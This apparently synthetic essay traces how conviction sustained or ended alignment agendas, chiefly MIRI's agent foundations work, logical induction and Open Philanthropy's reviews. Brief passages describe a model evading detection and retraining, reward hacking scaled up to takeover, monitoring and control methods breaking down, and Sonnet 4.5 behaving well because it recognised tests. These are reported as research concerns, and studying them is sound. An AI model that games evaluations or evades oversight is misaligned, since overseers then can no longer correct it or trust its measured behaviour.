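# Research champions in AI alignment: how conviction kept, changed or ended four agendas

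## What does it mean for an alignment agenda to have a champion?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train modern models by rewarding outputs that look good and penalising outputs that look bad, and the goals a model picks up may differ from the ones they had in mind. Paul Christiano, who heads a theory group called the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described one version of this problem in *Returning to ARC* (2026). A model penalised for bad behaviour may still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. If it is powerful enough, it has an incentive to stop humans from detecting the problem and retraining it.

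Alignment researchers organise their work into agendas, lines of research that each have a problem, a preferred method and an explanation of how success would make AI safer. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalogue of the field, describes agendas in much this form, and names some of the people working on each and estimates their number. It estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability, which applies whatever tools work to a chosen safety task. In an agenda that small, a few determined researchers can keep the work going or end it.

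Four agendas lasted for years on the conviction of a few people while much of the field doubted them:

- Agent foundations is mathematical research on what it is for an agent with limited computing power, itself part of the world it reasons about, to reason and act well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares championed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- Ambitious mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer most or all of what a neural network computes. Its best-known champion is Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic.
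- Debate is a training scheme in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, so that honesty should be the winning strategy. Its main champion is Geoffrey Irving.
- Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, and not what a human observer would believe. Christiano championed it at ARC.

### What champions do

The term "champion" comes from management research. An early use is Schon's 1963 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Champions for Radical New Inventions*. Later innovation research, surveyed in the handbook chapter *Promotors and Champions of Innovation*, uses it for people who commit enthusiastically to a new product or process and often develop it in addition to their official job. A champion of an alignment agenda is someone who keeps it supplied with work, people and money while many informed peers doubt it. The doubt is part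 of the definition because someone who leads an agenda that everybody already wants to fund is a manager, and the agenda does not depend on their conviction to survive.

Christiano's post announcing his return to ARC as executive director shows most of what a champion does. He defines the problem as finding mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, then using them to predict how a model will behave outside its training. He says the plan rests on two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He is looking for a chief of staff and an automation lead now, and for researchers within months. When a commenter objected that methods which fail to align today's models can hardly "scale" to superhuman ones, Christiano replied that by a breakdown he meant something narrower,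 the point at which developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He also raised one of the main arguments against his own project, that existing methods may be far from breaking down, in which case the danger is that they are applied badly, and a new theory would do little to fix that.

The fundraising is easier to see in Irving's case. He is founding a nonprofit called Resolution with colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of statistical theory to alignment. The founders want to raise $100–150 million at first, prepare for at least ten times as much if the early work goes well, and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They openly say that one large organisation is easier for donors to fund than several small ones.

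A champion can also keep a failing project alive. Royer (2003) studied companies that could not kill doomed projects and traced the failures to a fervent shared belief that the project would succeed, rather than to incompetence or bureaucratic inertia. The belief usually started with a project champion and spread through the organisation, often to the highest levels, growing stronger at each step. An alignment champion who recruits believers and persuades funders spreads belief in the same way, whether or not the idea is good. A commenter on one interpretability team's change of course blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the years in which his approach dominated. The commenter gave no evidence about why individual researchers joined, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis.

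### Why the evidence comes late

Champions of an alignment agenda cannot yet test their methods on the systems they are meant for, because nobody has built those systems. Christiano expects monitoring and control methods to fail once people who have only untrusted advice to rely on cannot recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Until methods break down, one that will eventually fail may produce the same test results on every available model as one that will keep working.

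Even results on today's models can mislead. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with awareness of evaluation from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction removed only part of that awareness, so the true rate may not be 8% either.

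Outsiders may also be unable to see whether theoretical work is advancing. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update argued that conceptual progress often looks like "that person is doing some weird thing over there" until a finished work lets everyone else understand it, as with Einstein and Darwin. Another commenter there worried about fake progress that most people cannot distinguish from the real kind. Both are probably right, so a lack of visible results and supporters' sense of momentum are both weak evidence about whether a theoretical agenda is succeeding.

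Christiano thinks that waiting for the evidence before starting work would leave it late. If existing methods fail, he expects people to have months or years to find a replacement, during a crisis that takes up their attention, and AI systems may not yet be good enough at conceptual research to find one for them. He also doubts that watching the failure will teach anyone how to fix it. In his view, a model that tried to take over a government would be doing a scaled-up version of what models already do when they hack a company for reward. Irving and his co-founders want reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, and they doubt that the purely empirical programmes at AI companies will supply them. If either argument holds, some people have to work for years on ideas that nobody can yet confirm, and conviction keeps them working. Conviction differs from credence, the probability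 a person gives to a claim, because someone can put all their effort into an idea they expect to fail.

Every agenda rests on two claims: that its method can do a certain technical job, and that doing the job would make a very capable AI system safe. Researchers can test the technical claim on networks they already have, or try to prove it, but testing the safety claim has to wait for systems that do not exist yet. Christiano says his agenda at ARC is now a specific and falsifiable bet, so he thinks there is a significant chance that, if the bet fails, ARC will find out within six to twelve months. A champion therefore cannot excuse every disappointing result by pointing out that superhuman AI has not arrived.

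### Four outcomes

Persistence means that an agenda's champion or their successors keep working on its problem after informed doubt or discouraging results have given them a reason to stop. An organisation that keeps its name and staff but works on something else has not persisted in this sense. The history of a championed agenda can take four turns, and the same agenda can take more than one of them.

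The champion may keep both the agenda and its method. Irving comes close to this with debate, which is still one of Resolution's research bets, although the founders say that all of the bets could fail.

A champion may instead keep the aim and change the method, as ARC seems to have done. The problem in ELK was how to get a model to report what it knows, and Christiano now hopes that mechanistic explanations will predict, among other things, when a model tells the truth only because it believes it is in training. He does not mention ELK by name in his post, so the continuity is a matter of interpretation. A pivot is a declared change of goal or method by an agenda's leaders. Pivots are hard to classify because almost any of them counts as a mere change of method if the aim is broad enough. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to which Nanda and his co-authors belong, still aims to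 help advanced AI go well, but it dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Because that goal defined the agenda, the team gave the agenda up, though it added that others need not.

The third possibility is that a champion gives up, as MIRI did. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research and said it should abandon any stereotypical MIRI belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) said an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research, though it continued to support some alignment work.

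An agenda can outlive its first champions' interest if other people carry it on, at least as long as someone funds it. Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team and that, after a little over a month out of work, he was getting back to the research anyway. Irving and his co-founders also list agent foundations among the areas that excite them.

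### Sustained or distorted

Conviction sustained an agenda if the work continued when outside judgement or early results would otherwise have ended it. Showing this requires evidence of a real threat, such as funders who declined, colleagues who left, or results that led other groups to work on something else. Growth alone is not enough. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, notes that mechanistic interpretability went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Conviction may explain why the first few worked on it, but fashion and hiring budgets could explain much of the later growth.

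Conviction distorted an agenda if its champions ignored contrary results, if they changed its goals without saying so, or if people and money stayed after the reasons for pursuing it had gone. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos developed useful versions of these tests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains in detail. He described science as a contest between research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its adherents protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of the predictions come true; otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos allowed scientists to persist even with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. By that standard, a champion can carry on after a bad result but must report it.

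Lakatos illustrated moved goals with a case from philosophy. Rudolf Carnap set out to show how evidence can partially confirm scientific theories. Each attempt raised sub-problems, and solving some of them raised others, until he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. From inside the programme this looked like steady progress. Nanda and his co-authors admit to a smaller episode of the same kind. They took up sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope of making any activation readable. Over the first six months they improved the technical scores but learned little about whether that hope was realistic. They then said so in public, which makes theirs a declared pivot. It would have been distortion if they had kept reporting better scores as progress.

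Royer's *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* uses SelectaVision, a videodisc player from the American electronics company RCA, as an example of a project that kept its funding after the reasons for it had gone. Some experts thought the technology obsolete when RCA built its first prototype in 1970. By 1977 every competitor had abandoned videodisc research, but RCA kept investing in what became one of the biggest flops in consumer electronics.

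SelectaVision survived for years, so it also shows why a project's survival proves little. The astronomers who followed Copernicus had better grounds for persisting. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones, but nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. In the meantime, heliocentric astronomy produced other successful predictions, such as the return of Halley's comet. Alignment researchers may also have much less time than the astronomers did. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. By that estimate, a decade on the wrong agenda would use all the time available.

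Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, draws encouragement from fields that people once dismissed as obscure or irrelevant, including neural networks and, before modern encryption, number theory. These examples are a fair warning against contempt for obscure fields, but they are weaker evidence for persistence because they are all successes, and nobody keeps a comparable list of obscure fields that stayed useless.

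A bad record is not conclusive either. With Lakatos's active help, his colleague Peter Urbach judged that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented large IQ gains between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos's friend and rival Paul Feyerabend had already objected that a rule that shuts down degenerating programmes will end some that would have recovered, while a rule that lets them continue if their supporters admit the bad record never requires anyone to stop. Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. The tests for sustaining and distorting have the same limit. We can use them to judge how a champion behaved given what was known at the time, but not to decide when a funder should withdraw.

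A champion can narrow that gap by setting a stopping condition in advance, meaning a result that would make them give up the agenda. Christiano's timeframe of six to twelve months is close to a stopping condition. He wrote in August 2026, so the window runs from February to August 2027, but he did not say which result would make him stop.

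## Why did MIRI pursue agent foundations for a decade, and why did it stop?

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mostly wrote about the risks of advanced AI and helped run conferences. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, nearly all of it on agent foundations. This was MIRI's main work for about four years. From 2017 until the agent foundations team left in June 2024, it was a smaller programme alongside other work. MIRI's best-known admission of failure, in December 2020, was about that other work.

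*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* names three challenges in building an aligned system. MIRI put most of its effort into one of them, designing an agent that reliably pursues its objectives, whatever they are, even in situations its programmers never imagined. MIRI chose this challenge partly because it offered the most questions that researchers could already work on.

Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, spent more than 100 hours trying to write out a detailed case for the agenda, but fell back on a simple one. Daniel Dewey (2017) set it out in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. The argument is that people will at some point lose the ability to intervene in a sufficiently capable AI system. Developers who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes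 in designing it, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. They should therefore understand what they are doing before they build it.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied under Dewey's post that this was a decent summary but too dramatic about small errors. He expected most seriously flawed designs either not to work or to go wrong so obviously that developers would notice. He worried more about early choices that look harmless and prove very hard to undo. His example was the early 1970s decision to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes.

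### The problems

MIRI wanted a theory of "logical uncertainty", or uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply, because any real system has limited computing power and will often have to act before it has worked out all those implications. Ordinary probability theory lets a reasoner be unsure whether a coin will land heads, but it requires certainty about everything that follows from the reasoner's beliefs, however long the proof would take. For example, the definition of π determines every digit, so even for a digit nobody has computed, the theory assigns probability 1 to the correct value and 0 to the other nine. A sensible person who cannot do the calculation would assign 10% to each.

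The second problem was how to choose when other parts of the world can predict or copy the chooser. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, recommends taking both boxes, since the money is already there or not. Someone who follows it usually leaves with a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence and recommends taking only the closed box. But it fails in medical versions, where a gene causes both an illness and a taste for a harmless pleasure. It recommends giving up the pleasure because indulging would be evidence of the gene, even though abstaining wouldn't prevent the illness. MIRI looked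 for one principled rule that does better than each theory where that theory fails. The problem is less artificial for software than for people, since others can copy a program or read its code.

The third problem was trust in successors. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. If the new version also acts on proofs, the old one needs some assurance that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, makes that assurance hard to get. It states that a consistent proof system can prove "if this claim is provable in the system, then it is true" only for claims it can already prove. A program can avoid this by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor does, but then each generation uses a weaker system than the last, and eventually a version can no longer prove that its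 successor is safe.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used a proof-checking system called HOL to implement a partial way round the obstacle. They assumed the existence of inaccessible cardinals, sets so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove they exist. Each extra cardinal allowed the system to accept one more layer of proofs about proofs. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers saw the result as a step towards solving a neat model problem, in which an operating system can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file.

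MIRI's researchers used formal logic because mathematics already had tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7", not because they expected future AI to run on it. Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be logic-based. The researchers imagined building an aligned system with vast resources, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and studied the problems they still could not solve.

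### Logical induction

Logical induction, the agenda's best-known result, grew out of two papers that each handled half of the problem of logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* presents a method that respects the logical relations between claims, so that two claims known to exclude each other never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* presents one that learns from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner becomes as confident that a distant digit is 5 as that it is 3. Soares conceded that neither paper was especially compelling alone. The researchers were surprised that the simplest methods for the two halves did not fit together, and their attempts to combine them led Scott Garrabrant and colleagues to logical induction, published in 2016.

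Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical claim pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Every day the method sets new prices, while a separate process searches for proofs and adds each claim it proves to a list. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader's computing time on day n is capped at some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. It can therefore run for longer as the days pass, but not long enough for the vast searches it would need to find every answer directly.

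The central requirement is that no such trader can exploit the market. To make this exact, call a world possible on day n if it

- marks every claim true or false,
- obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and
- agrees with everything proved by day n.

A trader's net worth in a possible world is the cash it has received, minus the cash it has spent, plus the value of its shares in that world. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and the worlds possible on each day, its net worth never drops below some fixed floor but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is any computable way of setting prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

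Among other things, this requirement forces the prices of a claim and its negation to add up to a dollar in the long run. If the market kept pricing a claim at 60 cents and its negation at 30, a trader could buy one share of each for 90 cents and be sure of a dollar, because exactly one of them pays. Repeating the purchase every day would earn the trader ten cents a day forever at no risk, so a logical inductor cannot keep such prices up.

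By the same reasoning, the market must learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a quick program writes out an endless series of provable claims, but each proof takes far longer to find than the claim takes to write. A trader can buy a share whenever the price is below 90 cents, wait for the proof and buy again. Its possible losses are bounded because it keeps only a few bets open at a time, but its profits would grow without limit if the market kept selling below 90 cents. So the market must learn to price such claims near a dollar long before anyone proves them. If no fast program can predict the digits of π better than chance, traders will profit whenever the price of a bet that a digit has a particular value stays away from 10 cents.

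Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the requirement. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders, with a cap on what each can lose, adds up their orders, and finds prices at which the combined orders could gain almost nothing in any world. Such prices always exist because the rules make traders change their orders smoothly as prices change. If the traders are buying a claim on balance, the algorithm can raise the claim's price, and at one dollar a buyer cannot gain anything. The allowed gain halves every day, so the total stays bounded.

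Logical induction therefore solved the problem the two earlier papers had left open, by giving a computable method that both respects logic and learns patterns. It was never meant to run on a real machine. When a reviewer objected that the method in *Inductive Coherence* took exponential time, Soares answered that the existing ideals of inductive reasoning could not be computed at all, so a method that could be computed, even in exponential time, was progress.

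The guarantees also hold only in the long run. Prices can be absurd for any finite number of days, and the theory gives no useful date by which the market will price a particular claim well. Good prices are also not enough for an agent to decide what to do. To choose between two actions, an agent must consider what would follow from the one it does not take, but a market that has learned which action the agent takes has little basis for pricing the consequences of the other. The problem of successors remained unsolved too, and was still central to Abram Demski's research when he left MIRI eight years later.

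### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy carried out an unusually thorough review of the agenda in 2016. By its account, MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one, the HOL paper, on systems that reason about their own proofs. Two of four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours on the agenda, and the advisers and grant staff then met for a day to compare impressions. The advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, so the champions of two other agendas helped to judge this one. Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longest, tended to be the most favourable.

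The review's design had a few weaknesses. The selection leaned towards newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. The fifth result, logical induction, was the agenda's strongest piece of work, but no outsider reviewed it because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano assessed it from a presentation instead.

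Reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The HOL paper was the main exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project (Open Philanthropy, *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda*, 2016).

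Despite the praise for that paper, the advisers were not optimistic about its use. One thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected future AI to rely on heuristics rather than prove theorems. Another called it a meaningful step on a problem they doubted was real. Every agenda depends on two claims, that the method can do its technical job and that the job matters for safety, and these reviewers judged them separately. The paper in which MIRI best supported the first claim was also the one where the advisers most clearly denied the second.

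The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, though it called the second judgement particularly tentative.

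MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. They were unimpressed, but the prediction was awkward because, if it was right, a bad review was little evidence about the agenda and couldn't hurt MIRI's case. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the review. Soares replied more usefully that MIRI deliberately chose questions that suited no established subfield, hoping that some deep problems were easy but neglected. Logical induction is decent evidence for that, since it came from combining two odd papers that few reviewers liked.

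Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. The funder had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Its reasons for making the grant had little to do with MIRI's papers. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people and more kinds of approach in the field, and thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the alignment problem early and in depth, when few others did. It also warned that in two or three years it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant without a stronger case for the research. This warning was closer to a stopping condition than anything in MIRI's replies.

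Conviction only partly explains why the agenda survived this verdict. The researchers carried on after qualified outsiders had told them that their work was probably not useful, and few other institutions would have housed it. But MIRI also had more than $2 million in reserve and other donors who covered most of its costs, so the review slowed its growth without threatening its existence.

### The argument over neural networks

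The following year, Dewey estimated a roughly 20% chance that agent foundations would significantly help developers build aligned AI, assuming the research matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other alignment research. He doubted that the agenda's formal descriptions would fit early advanced systems, especially if those systems arrived soon and resembled the neural networks of the time.

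He was doubtful partly because he could find no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real one. His main example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. AIXI resembles the work MIRI was doing. Two accomplished researchers told him that it inspired them, but as far as he could tell, nobody had applied it to real systems. Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He compared MIRI's work instead with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories became everyday tools. This comparison shows what success would look like but gives no reason to expect this agenda to achieve it.

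Dewey also noted that few AI researchers had taken up the agenda, although several prominent ones had adopted other ideas from MIRI. He did not think that unfamiliar writing and distance from academia fully explained this. Yet he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though it too had won fewer professional advocates than he would have expected. A philosophy journal later accepted one piece of that work, "Cheating Death in Damascus" by Soares and Ben Levinstein, according to MIRI.

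Like MIRI's critics, Soares did not expect the builders of the first smarter-than-human systems to have a principled understanding of how those systems reasoned. He thought the real disagreements were about how hard alignment would be without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. MIRI was more hopeful than its critics on the second point. This was important to its answer to the objection about neural networks, because if theory could lead developers to build a more understandable kind of system, it would not need to describe the kind they would otherwise have built. It was also a much larger bet than ordinary research, since it needed the mathematics to work and the industry to change course.

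Dewey thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of, an approach he took largely from Christiano. One commenter objected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that it was concrete enough to criticise, down to pseudocode, and that most of its known problems would also turn up in MIRI's agenda. Young agendas are hard to compare by the criticism they have received, since a proposal may attract few precise objections because it is vague or because nobody has read it.

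Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the yearly sum it had refused in 2016. It said the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so a large one to MIRI no longer risked looking like an outsized endorsement. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, because of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a small chance of being very valuable. That is a sensible basis for funding unusual work, although the decision depended heavily on one person's review. The grant was for general support, and MIRI was then moving most of its effort away from the research the reviewer had praised.

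### The closed research push

In 2017 MIRI began new projects that involved much more programming. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists their announced aims, including new low-level foundations for optimisation and forms of cognition that people could see into. Soares wrote there that he was most excited about the search for a practical way to build alignable AI without gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights a little at a time to reduce error. The projects were a more practical attempt at the bet behind Soares's answer to Open Philanthropy, that a different kind of AI could come first.

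Outsiders learned little else about it because MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default" in 2018. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says MIRI wanted to prevent misuse or other risks from spreading sensitive work. The worry was reasonable given that MIRI hoped to find a better foundation for building AI, which others might use to build dangerous systems sooner.

MIRI reported in December 2019 that the projects were making "steady progress", though it was disappointed by their concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon general AI might arrive. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the projects and others turned to new experiments. MIRI's leaders had become no more optimistic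 about anyone else's approach.

MIRI's verdict of "largely failed" did not cover its mathematical work on agent foundations. The same update described other research that had run in parallel, and highlighted two new frameworks in the spirit of the older agenda. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames do not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and treat the boundary as one of several ways to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, addresses reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Demski listed four pieces of his own, one of which he called a fairly large result in decision theory.

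When the closed push is tested for distortion, MIRI does well by Lakatos's standard that a programme's supporters must admit a bad record. After about four years, it published a plain admission that the push had failed and gave a reason, although it had donors to keep and no outsider could have exposed the failure. It also stopped giving the work its main effort while many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory.

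Secrecy made the failure harder to learn from. Soares could not tell whether the project had failed because the team carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory was flawed. Each explanation would give a different lesson to anyone thinking of trying again, but researchers outside MIRI could not help decide between them because they had never seen the work. Others may also repeat a failed approach if nobody publishes it. Demski, who worked at MIRI during these years, wrote in August 2024 that secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He thought this slowed the work significantly, though some at MIRI disagreed. He also never quite knew what was supposed to happen if the researchers found something good enough.

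Donors were in a similar position. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including some costs of moving staff during the pandemic. Most of the growth came in years when MIRI kept its largest research effort private. Open Philanthropy, which had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate, contributed $4.38 million in 2020. Some Open Philanthropy staff may have known more than the public did. Ordinary donors had to rely on MIRI's description of its own progress, so they could not have applied the tests for distortion while the work was going on.

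### Why the team left

Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022, while MIRI looked for a better plan and found none it wanted to adopt in full. Its strategy update of January 2024 put policy and communication first, though MIRI (2024) reported that April that it was still supporting several technical research programmes. By then it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development.

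In June, MIRI announced in its newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" as AI advanced. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, before deciding to part ways. MIRI called the team's work stellar.

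MIRI's leaders said that agent foundations was too slow, not that it was mistaken. No theorem had failed, and nobody had shown the problems to be irrelevant. Their conclusion was close to the one Open Philanthropy's advisers had reached eight years before, but their reason was different. The advisers doubted that the mathematics would apply to neural networks if those networks became transformative within 20 years, while MIRI's leaders came to doubt that it would be ready in time. Rapid progress in deep learning made both doubts more pressing.

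Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, though. A commenter on the newsletter asked why MIRI would call for a halt to frontier AI but drop the research that the extra years would be for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to want to keep supporting it. He personally thought it good that the work existed. On his account, the leaders would not have placed much weight on the agenda even with more time, which is a stronger judgement than the newsletter's wording conveys.

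One MIRI employee remembered the work more fondly. Giving a personal opinion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time", and thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. According to MIRI's official account, its failed push began in 2017, so the employee either misremembered the dates or meant a later effort.

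It is hard to see distortion in how the team ended, because people and money did not stay after the leaders' reasons had gone, except perhaps for a year or two at reduced scale. Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised the decisive doubt in 2016. Critics could say MIRI should have stopped then, but nobody yet knew how fast deep learning would advance, and from 2017 MIRI put its main effort into other work anyway. Critics could also argue that MIRI gave up the wrong thing. According to a summary of the post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020) distinguishes research that makes people less confused about intelligence from research that supplies a precise theory to build from. Only the second has to be finished before anyone builds the system. If the value lies mainly in reducing confusion, then partial results count, and a short deadline is a weaker reason to stop.

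### After MIRI

One outsider had drafted an open letter against the separation, arguing that future AI assistants might speed up such research if somebody kept it going. After talking to the team, the outsider decided not to publish it. An independent group could raise its own money and choose its own questions, and would no longer be part of an organisation that had lost hope in its work. The outsider spent several weeks trying to find the group a legal sponsor. By the time of the newsletter, the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and an umbrella organisation for individuals looked like the most realistic first step.

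In August 2024, soon after leaving MIRI, Demski had applied for grants and looked for jobs without securing funding, and had opened a page where readers could support him monthly. One commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of subscribers at the highest tier then available to earn a salary. Others suggested adding more expensive tiers, and someone soon signed up at $500.

Demski kept working on the problem of successors, under the name "tiling agents". An agent tiles if it preserves a chosen property, such as a safety constraint, whenever it modifies itself or builds another agent. Copying the property is easy, but the agent must also trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself. It cannot predict the successor's behaviour in detail, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Demski wanted to find conditions under which AI systems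 would trust their successors for good reasons, and conditions under which people could justifiably trust AI systems. He also planned to work in the open, through research calls that anyone could join and perhaps academic papers.

This is the clearest case of conviction sustaining agent foundations. In 2016 MIRI had reserves, and a sceptical funder had still paid. In 2024 the agenda lost its institution, its salaries and the support of the two men who had championed it, yet at least one of its researchers went back to the mathematics before he knew who would pay for it. Some people inside and outside MIRI had told him it was better to continue than to switch to something else, but his own conviction made him willing to do so without an assured salary.

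## Why did ambitious mechanistic interpretability split its supporters?

MIRI hoped theory could lead developers to build a kind of AI that people would understand from the start. Chris Olah, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, instead took the neural networks that developers were already training and tried to work out what those networks had learned.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the numbers used in those calculations, called weights, and the intermediate results are called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all these numbers, but nobody chose them, so nobody knows what most of them mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they mean. One classic safety goal of the ambitious version was to understand a model completely enough to rule out deception.

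### Features and circuits

At Google, Olah worked on ways to picture what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. He co-wrote the 2015 post behind DeepDream, a program that filled photographs with dogs and eyes. He then moved to OpenAI, where he led a small group called the Clarity team. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out three claims behind the group's work:

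- The basic unit of a network is the feature, a direction in its activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which carry out small algorithms that people can read and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations are 500 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A feature's direction in that space may line up with one neuron or combine many.

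In one of their circuits, a neuron that responds to cars takes input from earlier neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights are positive for windows in the upper part of the image and wheels in the lower part, and negative for the reverse. So a person can read the weights as a rule that cars have windows on top and wheels underneath.

Olah and his co-authors called their claims speculative and were prepared for some of them to be wrong. They compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

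*Zoom In* reflected Olah's belief that machine learning should put understanding first, as the natural sciences do. Few of his colleagues worked that way. Nanda told Wiblin that the field had advanced by giving simple, flexible algorithms enormous amounts of data, so researchers got used to judging a network by its output and ignoring what happened inside it. Olah left OpenAI to help found Anthropic in 2021 and continued the agenda there, now studying language models.

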